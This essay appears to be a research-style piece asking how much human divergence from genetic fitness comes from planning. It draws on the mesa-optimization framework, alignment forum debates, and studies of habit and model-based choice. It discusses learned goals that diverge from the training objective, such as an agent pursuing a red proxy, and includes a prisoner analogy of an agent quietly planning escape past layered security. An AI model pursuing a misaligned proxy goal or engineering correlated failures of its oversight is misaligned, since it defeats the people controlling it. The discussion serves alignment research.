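# Humans as partial optimizers: how much planning contributes to human divergence from genetic fitness

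## Humans as evolution's mesa-optimizers, and the objection that they mostly do not plan

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they lead their bearers to leave more descendants. An organism's fitness is its genetic contribution to later generations. Inclusive fitness also counts the organism's effect on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Over billions of years, natural selection produced humans, who can understand what genes are but mostly do not try to spread their own. For example, people take contraceptive pills, enter monasteries and spend their thirties focused on a career.

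AI safety researchers use this history as their standard example of how machine learning could go wrong. A training process keeps whichever version of a program scores well on some measure, but the resulting program may pursue something else. People who worry about this usually have in mind a program that plans. Humans do plan, but much of what they do comes from appetite, habit and copying other people, so it is unclear how much we can learn about planning machines from the human example. Settling that requires working out which parts of the human divergence from fitness come from planning.

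### What the 2019 definition requires

The usual vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer by what goes on inside it. A system is an optimizer if it searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies and so on) for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". An objective function is a rule that gives each possibility a score. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and keeps the best-scoring one is a clear example.

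A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without running any search. Its designer did the searching, among possible tools for holding water in. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which are trained to make few mistakes but do not, in general, search for anything themselves. So good results alone do not show that a system is an optimizer. An observer can always infer some objective that a system's behavior would serve (the "behavioral objective"), but for a bottle cap that objective is just to behave like a bottle cap.

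The mistake is easier to make with cleverer systems. OpenAI Five played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, and it looked very much as if it was trying to win. In an interview with Filan (2021), Evan Hubinger guessed that it was mostly a collection of heuristics, which are rules that link a cue to an action without comparing consequences.

A training process can produce a system that itself searches. The training process is then called the base optimizer, and it selects systems by the base objective, which programmers write. The system it produces is the mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta"), and its own internal criterion is the mesa-objective. Nobody writes this criterion, which is whatever happened to produce good scores during training. In the paper's toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Redness is a proxy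 for doors because it correlates with the training objective during selection, but the correlation can fail later. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may competently walk to the red objects.

### The passage on evolution

Hubinger and colleagues apply this scheme to biology. Natural selection is the base optimizer, and its objective is roughly inclusive fitness. In their account, most organisms are not trying to achieve anything. Plants, for example, only run heuristics that selection has already screened. Humans run heuristics too, but their brains also perform goal-directed search, which lets them do things with no precedent in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. This search does not aim at fitness, since people tend not to care about the frequency of their alleles (their particular variants of genes) in the population. When people pursue their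 own objectives in novel ways, they can therefore do very badly by the standard of fitness. The paper gives a possible decision not to have children as an example.

In a footnote, "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that the real situation with evolution is more complicated and that the comparison probably won't survive intense scrutiny. It offers the comparison as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". For an existence proof, one person who thinks through her options and plans a childless life is enough to show that selection can produce a searcher with objectives of its own. Her case does not show how common such people are, or how much of the human shortfall in descendants comes from searching at all.

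The same paper contains a small model that gives some reason to expect creatures that search a bit and follow rules for the rest. The model measures optimization power in bits, one for each halving of the options still in play. Suppose the world presents $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy, and the base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend them on tuning rules directly, but then it has to spread them over all $N$ situations. Or it can spend $f(x)$ of them on building a system that does $x$ bits of searching for itself, afresh, in whatever situation it meets. The best amount of built-in search is then

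$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As $N$ grows, the tuning term shrinks and built-in search dominates. Hubinger and colleagues use this to explain the difference between plants and humans. They argue that directly tuned policies have to stay very simple in a varied world, while an animal with a nervous system can use what it observes to work out the rest on the spot.

But the best answer can lie between the two extremes. Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x^{*}) = N$, so adding search helps until the next bit of it uses as much of $P$ as $N$ bits of tuning. If each further bit of search uses more of $P$ than the last (plausible for brains) and $P$ is large enough, some of $P$ is left over at that point and goes into tuned rules. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They also expect a penalty on thinking time to favor rules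 worked out in advance. Animals face such a penalty, since one that weighed its options at every loud noise would react too slowly to danger.

### Barnett's objection

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett (2019) argued that humans, the supposed prototype of a mesa-optimizer, clearly fail the definition if it is taken literally, because most human optimization is implicit. In the discussion under the post, he added that a brain making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so most of the optimization happens in whatever brings those few to mind, before any selecting starts. He also saw little reason to think that the brain then compares the alternatives against an explicit objective function. By "explicit" he meant that one could easily extract the content, and he predicted that extracting any coherent reward function from a human brain would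 be very difficult. He presented all of this as what he suspected and offered no measurements.

The part of the objection about explicitness seems weaker than the part about quantity. One commenter asked why an objective stored in the connections of a neural network should count for less than one written in symbols, if it serves the same function. Barnett answered that he was only applying the definition, which does include the word "explicitly". But Hubinger and colleagues admit that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", so this part of the objection relies heavily on that one word.

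The claim that people do little searching is harder to refute. Commenters cited the September 11 attackers, who surely searched among plans, and a person trying to get out of debt. Barnett agreed that listing possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and picking the cheapest would certainly count as search, and that terrorist organizations may do a lot of this, but he said he meant more typical human actions, such as walking around, seeking food, talking to others and working at a job. By then his claim was that "very little of our optimization is explicit", which is more defensible than his original one. A system that searches only occasionally still meets the definition of an optimizer. The rarity of search mainly makes it harder to predict people's behavior by treating them as optimizers. As Barnett put it, anyone who models people as maximizing some function will make predictable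 errors about them, and such a model would be little help to somebody trying to keep humans devoted to genetic fitness.

In the 2021 interview, Filan told Hubinger that he jumps at a loud noise, turns up for an interview because it is in the calendar, and cooks because he is hungry, without going through all possible sequences of actions to see which would leave him richest. He asked whether he was still a mesa-optimizer, and Hubinger gave a qualified yes. Hubinger replied that searching before every movement would take far too much computation, and that a person may well run on heuristics while using careful search to change them over time. He called humans "mesa-optimizers of a form" but "relatively non-central" ones, and warned that it is easy to go wrong by thinking too much about the evolution example.

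The remark about changing one's heuristics matters for estimating how much people plan. Filan inferred from it that someone who makes a plan at the start of the year is still a mesa-optimizer while merely carrying it out. Similarly, a childless woman might spend one afternoon deciding to be sterilized. That planning takes up very little of her life but determines nearly everything about her genetic fitness, because she never has children.

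### Being an optimizer, and having goals of one's own

Barnett wanted to replace "mesa-optimizers" with "malign generalization", a term he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. It means behaving competently in new conditions, but toward an outcome so unwanted that outright failure would have been better. Rohin Shah argued in the same thread that if "mesa-optimizer" does not describe humans well, then mesa-optimization cannot be the right view, and that researchers should retreat to malign generalization while they look for a better one.

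Vladimir Mikulik, one of the 2019 paper's five authors, sympathized with the complaint but did not want to concede that much. He separated two claims that the word "mesa-optimizer" combines. The first, which he labelled "Optimisers", is that agents are well described as optimizers, and he was happy to drop it. He cared about the second, "Mesa≠Base", which is that agents' own goals in general differ from the reward that training selected them for, however agents are best described. Humans, he wrote, "don't pose a counterexample to that".

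The two claims need different evidence. A man who spent every waking hour calculating how to have the most grandchildren would be strong evidence for Optimisers, even if he never diverged from fitness. A woman who never compared two options and just followed hunger, lust and the wish for status would count against Optimisers, but she would still have goals, none of which is fitness. So only Mesa≠Base requires humans to diverge from fitness, and it could be true of people who never planned anything.

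Mikulik's claim does require a system to have goals. He anticipated the objection that the concept of a goal is less well established than his claim assumes, and answered that any view on which goals are meaningful will allow a system's goal to differ from the criterion that selected it. That seems right for hunger, but it is less clearly right for a plant that grows toward a street lamp, because the plant may have no goal to compare with that criterion, only a rule that misfires.

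Another comment in the thread ordered the possible worries by how much they assume. The one that assumes least is that a system generalizes badly in some arbitrary way. The one that assumes most is that it contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. The middle one is that the system can sensibly be called goal-directed and its goal differs from the base objective. The commenter wanted researchers to worry about the middle case, but thought that most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the fully explicit one. Mikulik agreed, and added that he usually means the middle case by "mesa-optimizer", though strictly he should not.

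### Partial optimizers

Humans fit that in-between description most of the time and do explicit search some of the time. Such a system can be called a partial optimizer, because search produces some of its behavior, while drives, habits and fixed rules produce the rest. *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* uses "partial optimisation" in a related sense that concerns shifting objectives. Its author reports having no global objective that holds over a lifetime, and thinks this is basically true of any feasible intelligent system in the real world. A partial optimizer in the sense used here could hold one objective all its life and still act from habit on most days.

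Planning means comparing possible actions by their predicted consequences before acting. A drive is an evolved motivation, such as hunger, lust or concern for status, that tended to increase fitness in ancestral conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular account of the 2019 paper, illustrates both with the example of getting a slice of Swiss cheese from the fridge. The writer inherited hunger rather than an instinct to open the fridge, and he figured out that the fridge was the best way to satisfy his hunger. The post uses contraception to show how a drive can diverge from fitness. The sex drive used to lead reliably to children, but it no longer does, and knowing this does not make the writer want children instead of sex.

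Even contraception can involve drives and imitation as well as planning. A couple on the pill have a sex drive that evolved by natural selection. They may also have thought hard about when to have a child, or they may be doing what all their friends do. The chemists who developed the pill planned too, but decades earlier and for their own reasons. One way to define planning's contribution to human divergence from genetic fitness is to ask how much of the shortfall would remain if people kept the same drives and habits but never compared consequences. Other animals offer a partial check, because some fall into evolutionary traps, in which a changed environment makes a formerly useful cue lead to a harmful choice.

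Divergence is the shortfall between what a creature does and what would serve its fitness. Its size depends on the baseline: a mother of two has a different shortfall relative to the most children she could have raised than relative to her great-grandmother's family. For whole populations, the usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current age-specific birth rates. That rate fell steeply during the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones.

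The share of time a system spends planning may be a poor guide to the risk it poses. A commenter under Barnett's post imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape in every free moment. Carol reads and socializes, and would walk out only if she came upon an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour watching the guards and working out how to escape. Bob resembles Carol psychologically, but he is nearly as dangerous to the prison as Alice. Five layers of security, each 90% reliable, will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty if the layers fail independently, but Bob will engineer a situation in which they all fail at once. The commenter concluded that what matters is whether explicit search for a misaligned goal explains any non-negligible part of a system's behavior. The story assumes that Bob spends his hour on the one thing the prison exists to prevent.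 Human planning may work against fitness in that way, or it may mostly concern everyday matters such as meals and rent.

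## Measuring the gap between human behavior and genetic fitness

To find out how far human planning works against fitness, one first has to count fitness somehow. Counting a woman's children is the obvious way, but it gives a childless aunt a score of zero even if she kept two of her nieces alive. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how to credit her. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favors a trait that affects relatives if

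$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the trait costs its bearer, $b$ is the number of extra offspring a relative gains, and $r$ is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings).

*Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* estimates the costs and benefits for birds that help at a relative's nest. Helping lowers the helper's survival rate by 23 percentage points, which reduces its future male recruits (sons that grow up to join the breeding population) by about 0.06. Multiplying out the paper's figures, the helped brood of about nine gains roughly 0.29 male recruits. The helper's relatedness to that brood is 0.16, against 0.48 to recruits of its own, so the gain is worth about 0.047 and the loss about 0.029, and helping raises the helper's inclusive fitness. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* cautions that field estimates of this kind do not really test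 the rule, since the answer depends on how one defines costs and benefits, but they do show how the arithmetic works.

Inclusive fitness weights an individual's effects on relatives by relatedness. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch 2017) explains that Hamilton's definition also removes the effects of others' help or harm from the individual's own number of offspring. So an aunt gets credit for nieces who would have died without her, and her sister loses that credit. But a niece counts half as much as a daughter (one quarter against one half), so the aunt has to save two nieces to match one child of her own. Helping relatives can shrink the shortfall of people with few children, though it would take a lot of help to remove it. It is usually hard to know who saved whom, so most figures on human fertility are simply counts of children.

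### Choosing a yardstick

Even with an agreed way of counting, "humans diverge from fitness" can mean several things. For example, a woman in a rich country might have two children who both grow up, while the women around her average 1.6.

With modern medicine and enough determination, a woman today could probably raise eight children, far more than most women have, and donating eggs would add more biological children. The gap is much larger for men. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children. Almost everyone falls far short by this measure, and the size of the gap depends on technology. When the first sperm banks opened, the gap grew for every man who ignored them, even though his behavior hadn't changed.

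A woman today who has two children does about as well as her distant ancestors did, if one counts only children who survive to have children themselves. Human numbers grew so slowly for most of prehistory that the average woman cannot have had many more than two such children, however many she bore. If one counts births instead, the modern woman's great-great-grandmother probably had far more than she does. A comparison with ancestors can therefore show a steep decline or almost none, depending on whether one counts births or surviving children.

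By relative gene frequency, the woman is ahead. *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* defines the relative fitness of a type $i$ as its share of the descendant population, $q_i'$, divided by its share of the ancestral one, $q_i$. The average then has to come out at one:

$$w_i = \frac{q_i'}{q_i}, \qquad \sum_i q_i w_i = \sum_i q_i' = 1$$

If we ignore differences in when people have children, her relative fitness is about 1.25, because she has two children and others average 1.6. If everyone had half as many children, nobody's relative fitness would change. This measure therefore can't show humanity as a whole falling short, only some people falling behind others. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, point out that one cannot compare relative fitness across populations, and that models built on it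 set population size independently of fitness, so the population never shrinks however low its fitness drops.

One can also look at the size of the species instead of at individuals. By this measure, humans are doing extremely well, with a population of about eight billion.

The number of generations measured also matters. Smith and colleagues distinguish the short-term fitness that a model assigns to a type, such as its expected number of surviving offspring, from the long-term fate that a modeler derives from it. The two can differ. In principle, a couple with two well-provided children could have more great-grandchildren than a couple with five poor ones, but only data on several generations can show whether this happens.

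### Human numbers as evidence of success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell uses the size of the human population to argue that human evolution, the standard example of failed alignment, is actually a success. He takes evolution's utility function to be roughly the number of copies of the genes that define humans, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. He doesn't show how he calculated this figure, but says the exact definition doesn't matter because humans are a success on any reasonable one.

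Cannell describes failure as a species becoming too intelligent to bother reproducing and dying out. If that had happened, he says, archaeologists would now be digging up cities built by intelligent dinosaurs. He concedes that nobody would be here to discuss the matter if human ancestors had failed in this way, but says that traces of other species' failures could still have turned up. One commenter replied that there may be no such ruins simply because intelligence is rare. Because only one technological species is known, the absence of ruins is weak evidence either way.

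The main objection came from a commenter, TekhneMakre, who said that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that become numerous. In TekhneMakre's example, carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but each copy of A makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. A spreads until everyone has it, even if the species dwindles as a result, and B disappears. TekhneMakre added that selection comes closer to favoring absolute numbers while a species still has room to grow, but only until the species fills the space and competition becomes zero-sum again.

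Biologists have long known of cases like gene A. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with recognizing that selection can lower a population's average fitness when a genotype's fitness depends on how common it is. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala gives an example from a textbook. Some fruit-bearing bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbors, which weaken and die. Eventually the whole population consists of trees that shade each other, put their energy into wood and produce much less fruit than the bushes did.

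Cannell answered that a gene like A could destroy its own carriers, which creates selection against such genes at the level of groups and species. TekhneMakre agreed that selection between groups exists but said nearly all the selection that produced humans happened within the species. That seems right, because individuals succeed or fail in every generation, while species rarely form or go extinct.

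However, the objection does not show that humanity as a whole has failed by the standard of relative frequency, since humanity's average relative fitness is always one. TekhneMakre's charge was that people could make their own genes more common in the next generation than they do, and often knowingly pass up the chance. In their later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), TekhneMakre said that present-day misalignment has to be judged against a counterfactual, namely how much fitness people could get today if they were anything like fitness maximizers. So Cannell is right that the species is numerous, and TekhneMakre is also right that most people pass up descendants they could have had.

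They also disagreed about whether it matters why someone leaves no children. Cannell thought it doesn't, because an early death and a decision not to reproduce are just failures of different organs. TekhneMakre thought it matters a great deal, because a decision reveals what the person is trying to do. Working out what planning contributes requires TekhneMakre's distinction. A girl who dies of malaria at twelve and a woman who chooses sterilization may both leave no descendants, but only the woman planned it. A large population is also weak evidence of what people aim for, because they build technology for purposes of their own, and population growth can follow as a side effect.

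By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution's utility function, reasoning that evolution has no such function because it has no preferences about the long-run future. TekhneMakre instead used the term "selection-misalignment", in which a process selects hard for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. This is close to Mikulik's "Mesa≠Base" claim.

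### Whether selection has a single target

Sotala goes further and denies that evolution optimized humans for fitness at all. He imagines a breeder selecting for lighter color in a population of 100 moths, where a "light" allele starts at 60% and a "dark" allele at 40%. The breeder lets all the light moths, three quarters of the intermediate moths and half of the dark moths breed, and each chosen moth contributes 100 gametes. The 120 copies of the light allele become 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the 80 copies of the dark allele become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. Sotala says it would be odd to describe this as optimizing for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the fitness figures measure how strongly he favored them, with the same equations applying if birds do the selecting instead.

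In nature the favored trait also keeps changing. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can wipe out competitors that lack the antidote. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin worth making again. Sotala concludes that we should expect humans to pursue the particular things selection favored, such as sex, children, status and art, and that they still do. Even limiting family size is an old practice. He cites *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births in one study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia ended in infanticide.

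A commenter under the post agreed with most of these facts but thought they left the standard argument intact. A moth breeder picks a color and lets moths of that color have more offspring. In the wild, the environment determines which moths survive and reproduce, and the color follows from that. If dark moths spread when darkness helps them survive and light moths spread when lightness does, survival and reproduction are closer to what selection optimizes than any color is. The commenter compared this to AlphaGo, a program that learned to play Go. The tactics that worked for it changed as its opponents improved, but it was always rewarded for winning. Sotala replied that AlphaGo's training consistently pushed it toward one goal, whereas evolution gave humans a mixture of motives, some only loosely connected to having children.

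Another commenter objected that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and uses a lot of energy. The same commenter told male readers that they could raise their fitness by more than 10,000% by donating sperm, with almost no downside. Sotala answered that ancestral environments had no sperm banks, so selection never favored using them, which explains the gap without reducing it.

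In his reply to the commenter who brought up AlphaGo, Sotala also separated two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepted the weak version, that a behavior can persist after its consequences for fitness have changed, but rejected the strong one, that human history gives good reason to expect behavior to depart from its original purpose beyond recognition. The commenter answered that the argument had only ever needed the weak version. That version is also enough for measuring divergence. Fitness can serve as a yardstick for humans whether or not it was ever a target, just as a breeder who cares only about color can still count how many offspring each moth left.

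### Scoring the drives one by one

If selection gave people many motives, one could also assess how well each has survived in modern life. Dynomight scored seven subgoals this way, taking them from a 2010 psychological model that relates human motives to reproduction. A score of 10 means that people pursue the subgoal as strongly as they did in the evolutionary past, and 0 means that they ignore it.

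| Subgoal | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Immediate physiological needs | 9.5 |
| Self-protection | 9 |
| Affiliation (friends and family) | 6 |
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |

The scores average 8.2, which dynomight calls remarkably high. Dynomight writes of the scores, "I made up some numbers," and expects other people's to differ, but maintains that the overall conclusion would hold up.

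Another problem with the average is that it gives each subgoal equal weight, although the subgoals don't contribute equally or independently to fitness. Better data would not solve this. Someone who scored 10 on the first six subgoals and 0 on parenting would average 8.6, which is higher than dynomight's estimate for people in general, but might well have no children.

The exercise separates two ways divergence can arise. People may care less about a subgoal than their ancestors did, or they may pursue all the old subgoals even though doing so no longer leads to fitness. Dynomight leans toward the second explanation, since none of the seven subgoals gives anyone a reason to donate sperm or eggs, but also gives the counterargument that birth rates are falling mainly because people don't care enough about parenting. Dynomight attributes much of the failure to intelligence, because people who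 can think and plan are better at getting the rewards of a subgoal without the reproduction that used to come with it. Testing this would require separating the effect of planning from the effect of the new surroundings.

### Dividing the gap between planning and surroundings

In a hypothetical example, women with ordinary human drives live in either ancestral or modern surroundings, and either can or cannot compare the consequences of their actions. The table gives made-up numbers of surviving children per woman for each of the four combinations.

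| | Without planning | With planning |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral surroundings | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Modern surroundings | 6.0 | 1.6 |

In ancestral surroundings, planning adds 0.4 children per woman, because a woman who thinks ahead about food and shelter keeps more of her children alive. In modern surroundings, planning reduces the number by 4.4. A woman who never plans has many children, nearly all of whom survive because of medicine, while a woman who plans uses contraception to make room for other things she wants.

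Going from the top left of the table to the bottom right, the number of children falls from 2.0 to 1.6, a change of −0.4. How much of this is due to planning depends on which change one makes first. If planning comes first, it adds 0.4, and the modern surroundings then remove 0.8. If the surroundings change first, they add 4.0, and planning then removes 4.4. A standard way of avoiding the choice is to average over both orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value:

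$$\text{planning: } \frac{0.4 + (-4.4)}{2} = -2.0 \qquad \text{surroundings: } \frac{4.0 + (-0.8)}{2} = +1.6$$

The two averages add up to the total change of −0.4, but no comparison in the table shows planning reducing the number of children by 2.0. As percentages, the averages make planning responsible for 500% of the decline and the surroundings for −400%, which is absurd. Without averaging, planning's share is −100% in one order and 1,100% in the other.

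The two causes interact. If their effects were additive, planning would make the same difference in both rows, and the order wouldn't matter. Interactions cause the same problem for Hamilton's inclusive fitness. Birch agrees with critics that offspring can be credited to the individuals who caused them only if reproductive success is a sum of separate contributions. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* likewise calls inclusive fitness undefined to the extent that effects are not additive. Birch responds that additivity holds approximately under a certain kind of weak selection. A similar approximation might work for planning if planning changed family size only slightly, but in the table it lowers the result from 6.0 to 1.6.

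The starting point is also questionable, because our ancestors could plan. The historical change in the example therefore runs down the right-hand column, from 2.4 to 1.6, with planning present at both ends. The same change in surroundings would have tripled the number of surviving children among women who never planned, so the decline is hard to attribute to the surroundings alone, even though only they changed.

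Even in modern surroundings, the share of the present shortfall that would disappear if people stopped planning depends on how many surviving children a woman is assumed to be able to attain. If she could attain eight, planners fall short by 6.4 and non-planners by 2.0, so planning accounts for 69% of the gap. If donating eggs raises the attainable number to 20, the shortfalls become 18.4 and 14.0, and planning's share drops to 24%, although the difference between the two groups is still 4.4 children.

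Even that figure applies only to planning for ordinary human goals. Suppose another woman plans just as well but wants only to spread her genes. She would have 2.5 surviving children in an ancestral environment and eight in a modern one (these numbers are also invented), so planning adds 0.5 children in the first and 2.0 in the second. In the ancestral environment she does hardly better than the ordinary planner, because ordinary human goals also tended to produce surviving children. In the modern environment, the same planning ability raises her fitness but lowers the ordinary planner's.

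Real people rarely behave like fitness maximizers. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks readers whether they would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. A fitness maximizer would accept. TekhneMakre names a few people who come closer than most, including prolific sperm donors and women who freely decide to have a dozen children.

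No single percentage of human divergence from genetic fitness is due to planning. Comparisons that change one thing at a time are still informative if we state what stays fixed. If two groups of women live in the same surroundings and want the same things, but only one group can carry out its plans about childbearing, the difference in how many children they have estimates the effect of planning in that setting. People who want unusually large families show what similar planning does when the goal is different. Animals that do not plan show how badly drives and heuristics alone can misfire when surroundings change.

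The 6.0 in the table is the hardest number to estimate, because no human population has had modern medicine without planning. The medicine is a product of earlier planning. Populations in which death rates fell before couples had much control over births probably come closest, but people in them still planned many other things.

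## How much of human behavior is planned

Barnett guessed that people weigh at most three or four alternatives and rely mostly on heuristics. Psychologists and neuroscientists have collected relevant data. Some interrupted people during the day to ask what they were doing. Others built games in which a player who looks ahead makes different moves from one who repeats whatever worked before.

### Choosing by consequences and choosing by past reward

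Suppose a man drives to work over a bridge every day, and one morning he hears on the radio that it has closed. If he chooses by predicting consequences, he takes another road at once. If he relies instead on how well each road has worked in the past, he heads for the bridge as usual and switches only after a few mornings in traffic.

Neuroscientists call a choice "model-based" when a person makes it by predicting consequences, using an internal model of what each action leads to. *Models of morality* describes this as a search through a decision tree for the actions with the best outcome. The search takes a lot of computation and can become unmanageable when the tree has many branches. In "model-free" choice, each action in each situation has a stored value that depends on how well it turned out before, and the person takes the action with the highest value. This is quick because it needs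 no search, but the stored values go out of date when the world changes. The paper also describes Pavlovian responses, which are automatic movements toward attractive things and away from unpleasant ones.

So far, "planning" has meant model-based choice. Habits fit the model-free description fairly well, although psychologists often define a habit more simply, as an action that a familiar setting triggers after enough repetition. Drives can work through either kind of choice. For example, hunger makes food rewarding, and a hungry person may plan a meal or go to the fridge without planning to.

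### A game that separates the two

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011), 17 adults played a game for small sums of money in a brain scanner. On each of 201 trials, the player first chose between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen the other 30%. On the second screen, the player chose between two more options. Each option's chance of paying out drifted between 25% and 75%, so players had to keep learning. The odds of reaching each screen stayed fixed, and players knew that each character favored one screen but had to learn which.

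The rare transitions show whether a player is planning. Say a player picks the character on the left, which usually leads to a pink screen, but lands on a blue screen and wins there. A player who just repeats choices that led to a win will pick left again, while one who plans will switch to the character on the right, because the blue screen now looks better and the right character leads there more reliably.

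The arithmetic is short. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives the standard model-free rule, which in its simplest form is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $Q$ is an action's stored value, $\delta$ is the prediction error (how much better things went than expected) and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose every option starts at 0.5, a win counts as 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The winning option on the blue screen then rises to $0.5 + 0.2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. If the left character gets full credit for the win, it also rises to 0.6, while the right character stays at 0.5. A planner works out the characters' values from where they lead:

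$$\text{left: } 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53 \qquad \text{right: } 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

So the same win favors left for one player and right for the other.

Real players did some of both. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as simple reinforcement predicts. But the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which only matters to someone using a model of the game. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula in which each character's value is a weighted mixture:

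$$Q(a) = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}}(a) + (1 - w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}(a)$$

The median $w$ was 0.39, which leaves 61% of the weight on stored values. The middle half of players ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. In the example above, the median player would value left at about 0.57 and right at about 0.53, so they would lean toward repeating the choice.

The 39% weight describes how much the valuation from planning counts within a choice in one game, not the share of choices that people plan. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game gave players no real incentive to plan, and uses data from a newer version in which planning earns larger rewards. People may plan less when they have little to gain from it.

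Some choices that look model-free may also have more structure than the formula allows. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a proposal by Balleine and Dezfouli that people combine actions into chunks. A regular tea drinker may put the teabag in the pot, add water and pour the tea as a single action, "make tea". Once she selects it, the steps run automatically. A player who had combined "left, then the upper option" into a chunk might repeat the whole chunk after a win, whatever the transition had been. That would look like choice by stored value even if she had picked the chunk with its outcome in mind.

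### Habits during an ordinary day

The game doesn't show how often people plan in daily life. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) had students at Texas A&M University write down what they were doing and thinking each time a wristwatch chimed, once an hour. One study followed 70 students for a day, and another followed 209 for two days. An action counted as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of actions in the smaller study and 43% in the larger one. Wood and colleagues had expected the larger study to pick up more habits because it let students list several actions at once. People who can name only one action tend to pick the one that needs their attention.

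The proportion varied by activity. Habits accounted for 88% of entries about hygiene and appearance, 47% of those about social life and 32% of those about schoolwork. Students' minds also wandered more during habits. In the larger study, their thoughts matched what they were doing for 44% of habits and 60% of other actions. The gap was similar when comparing only driving and watching television, so it doesn't just reflect habits being easier tasks. But thinking about an action doesn't mean planning it. A student who thought "This dinner stinks" while eating counted as thinking about the action.

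*How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes starting an action from carrying it out. For example, someone may decide to visit a new restaurant after some thought, then drive there almost automatically. The researchers asked 105 people in the UK and Australia about their current behavior six times a day for a week. Habit started 65% of the actions and helped carry out 88%, while 76% were in line with people's intentions. Since 65% and 76% add up to 141%, at least 41% of the actions were both started by habit and in line with their intentions. This fits a complaint by Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) that researchers too often treat behavior as either completely goal-directed or completely unaffected by goals.

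The studies measured habit differently, so the rise from 43% to 65% is not evidence that people have become more habitual. People may also misjudge their own habits. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* (Mazar and Wood, 2022) studied coffee drinking among 112 students and helping behavior among 809 adults, and found that people tended to attribute their behavior to inner states such as mood and to overlook habit. If participants in the 2025 study did the same, habit may have started more than 65% of their actions.

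Actions that don't start from habit may still involve no planning. The other 35% presumably includes answering a ringing phone, eating cake because a colleague offered some and following friends to a bar. If the self-reports are roughly right, people probably begin well under a third of their actions by comparing consequences afresh. Barnett therefore seems to be right about ordinary actions such as walking around and seeking food.

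### How far ahead people look

People can plan quite a lot when a task demands it. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), people used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Every move won or lost something, and the aim was to get the highest total over a sequence of two to eight moves. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. On half the trials, players had to choose the entire sequence before making any move.

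A model that evaluates every sequence to its end matched 77% of the players' choices. A version that sometimes stops early fit the choices better, and much better than a model of habit did. Players mostly stopped evaluating a sequence when it reached a large loss, even if a larger gain followed. This shortcut cost one group nothing, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. It cost two other groups money, but they kept using it. Huys and colleagues concluded that the shortcut is a Pavlovian reflex, triggered during planning by imagining the loss.

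Past experience also interfered with players' choices. From one of the boxes, a move that lost 20 often led to a large reward. With only one move left, players could not reach that reward and would have won 20 by pressing the other key, but they still took the loss on about 40% of such trials. A model that included both the shortcut and this learned attraction to the losing move matched 91% of choices.

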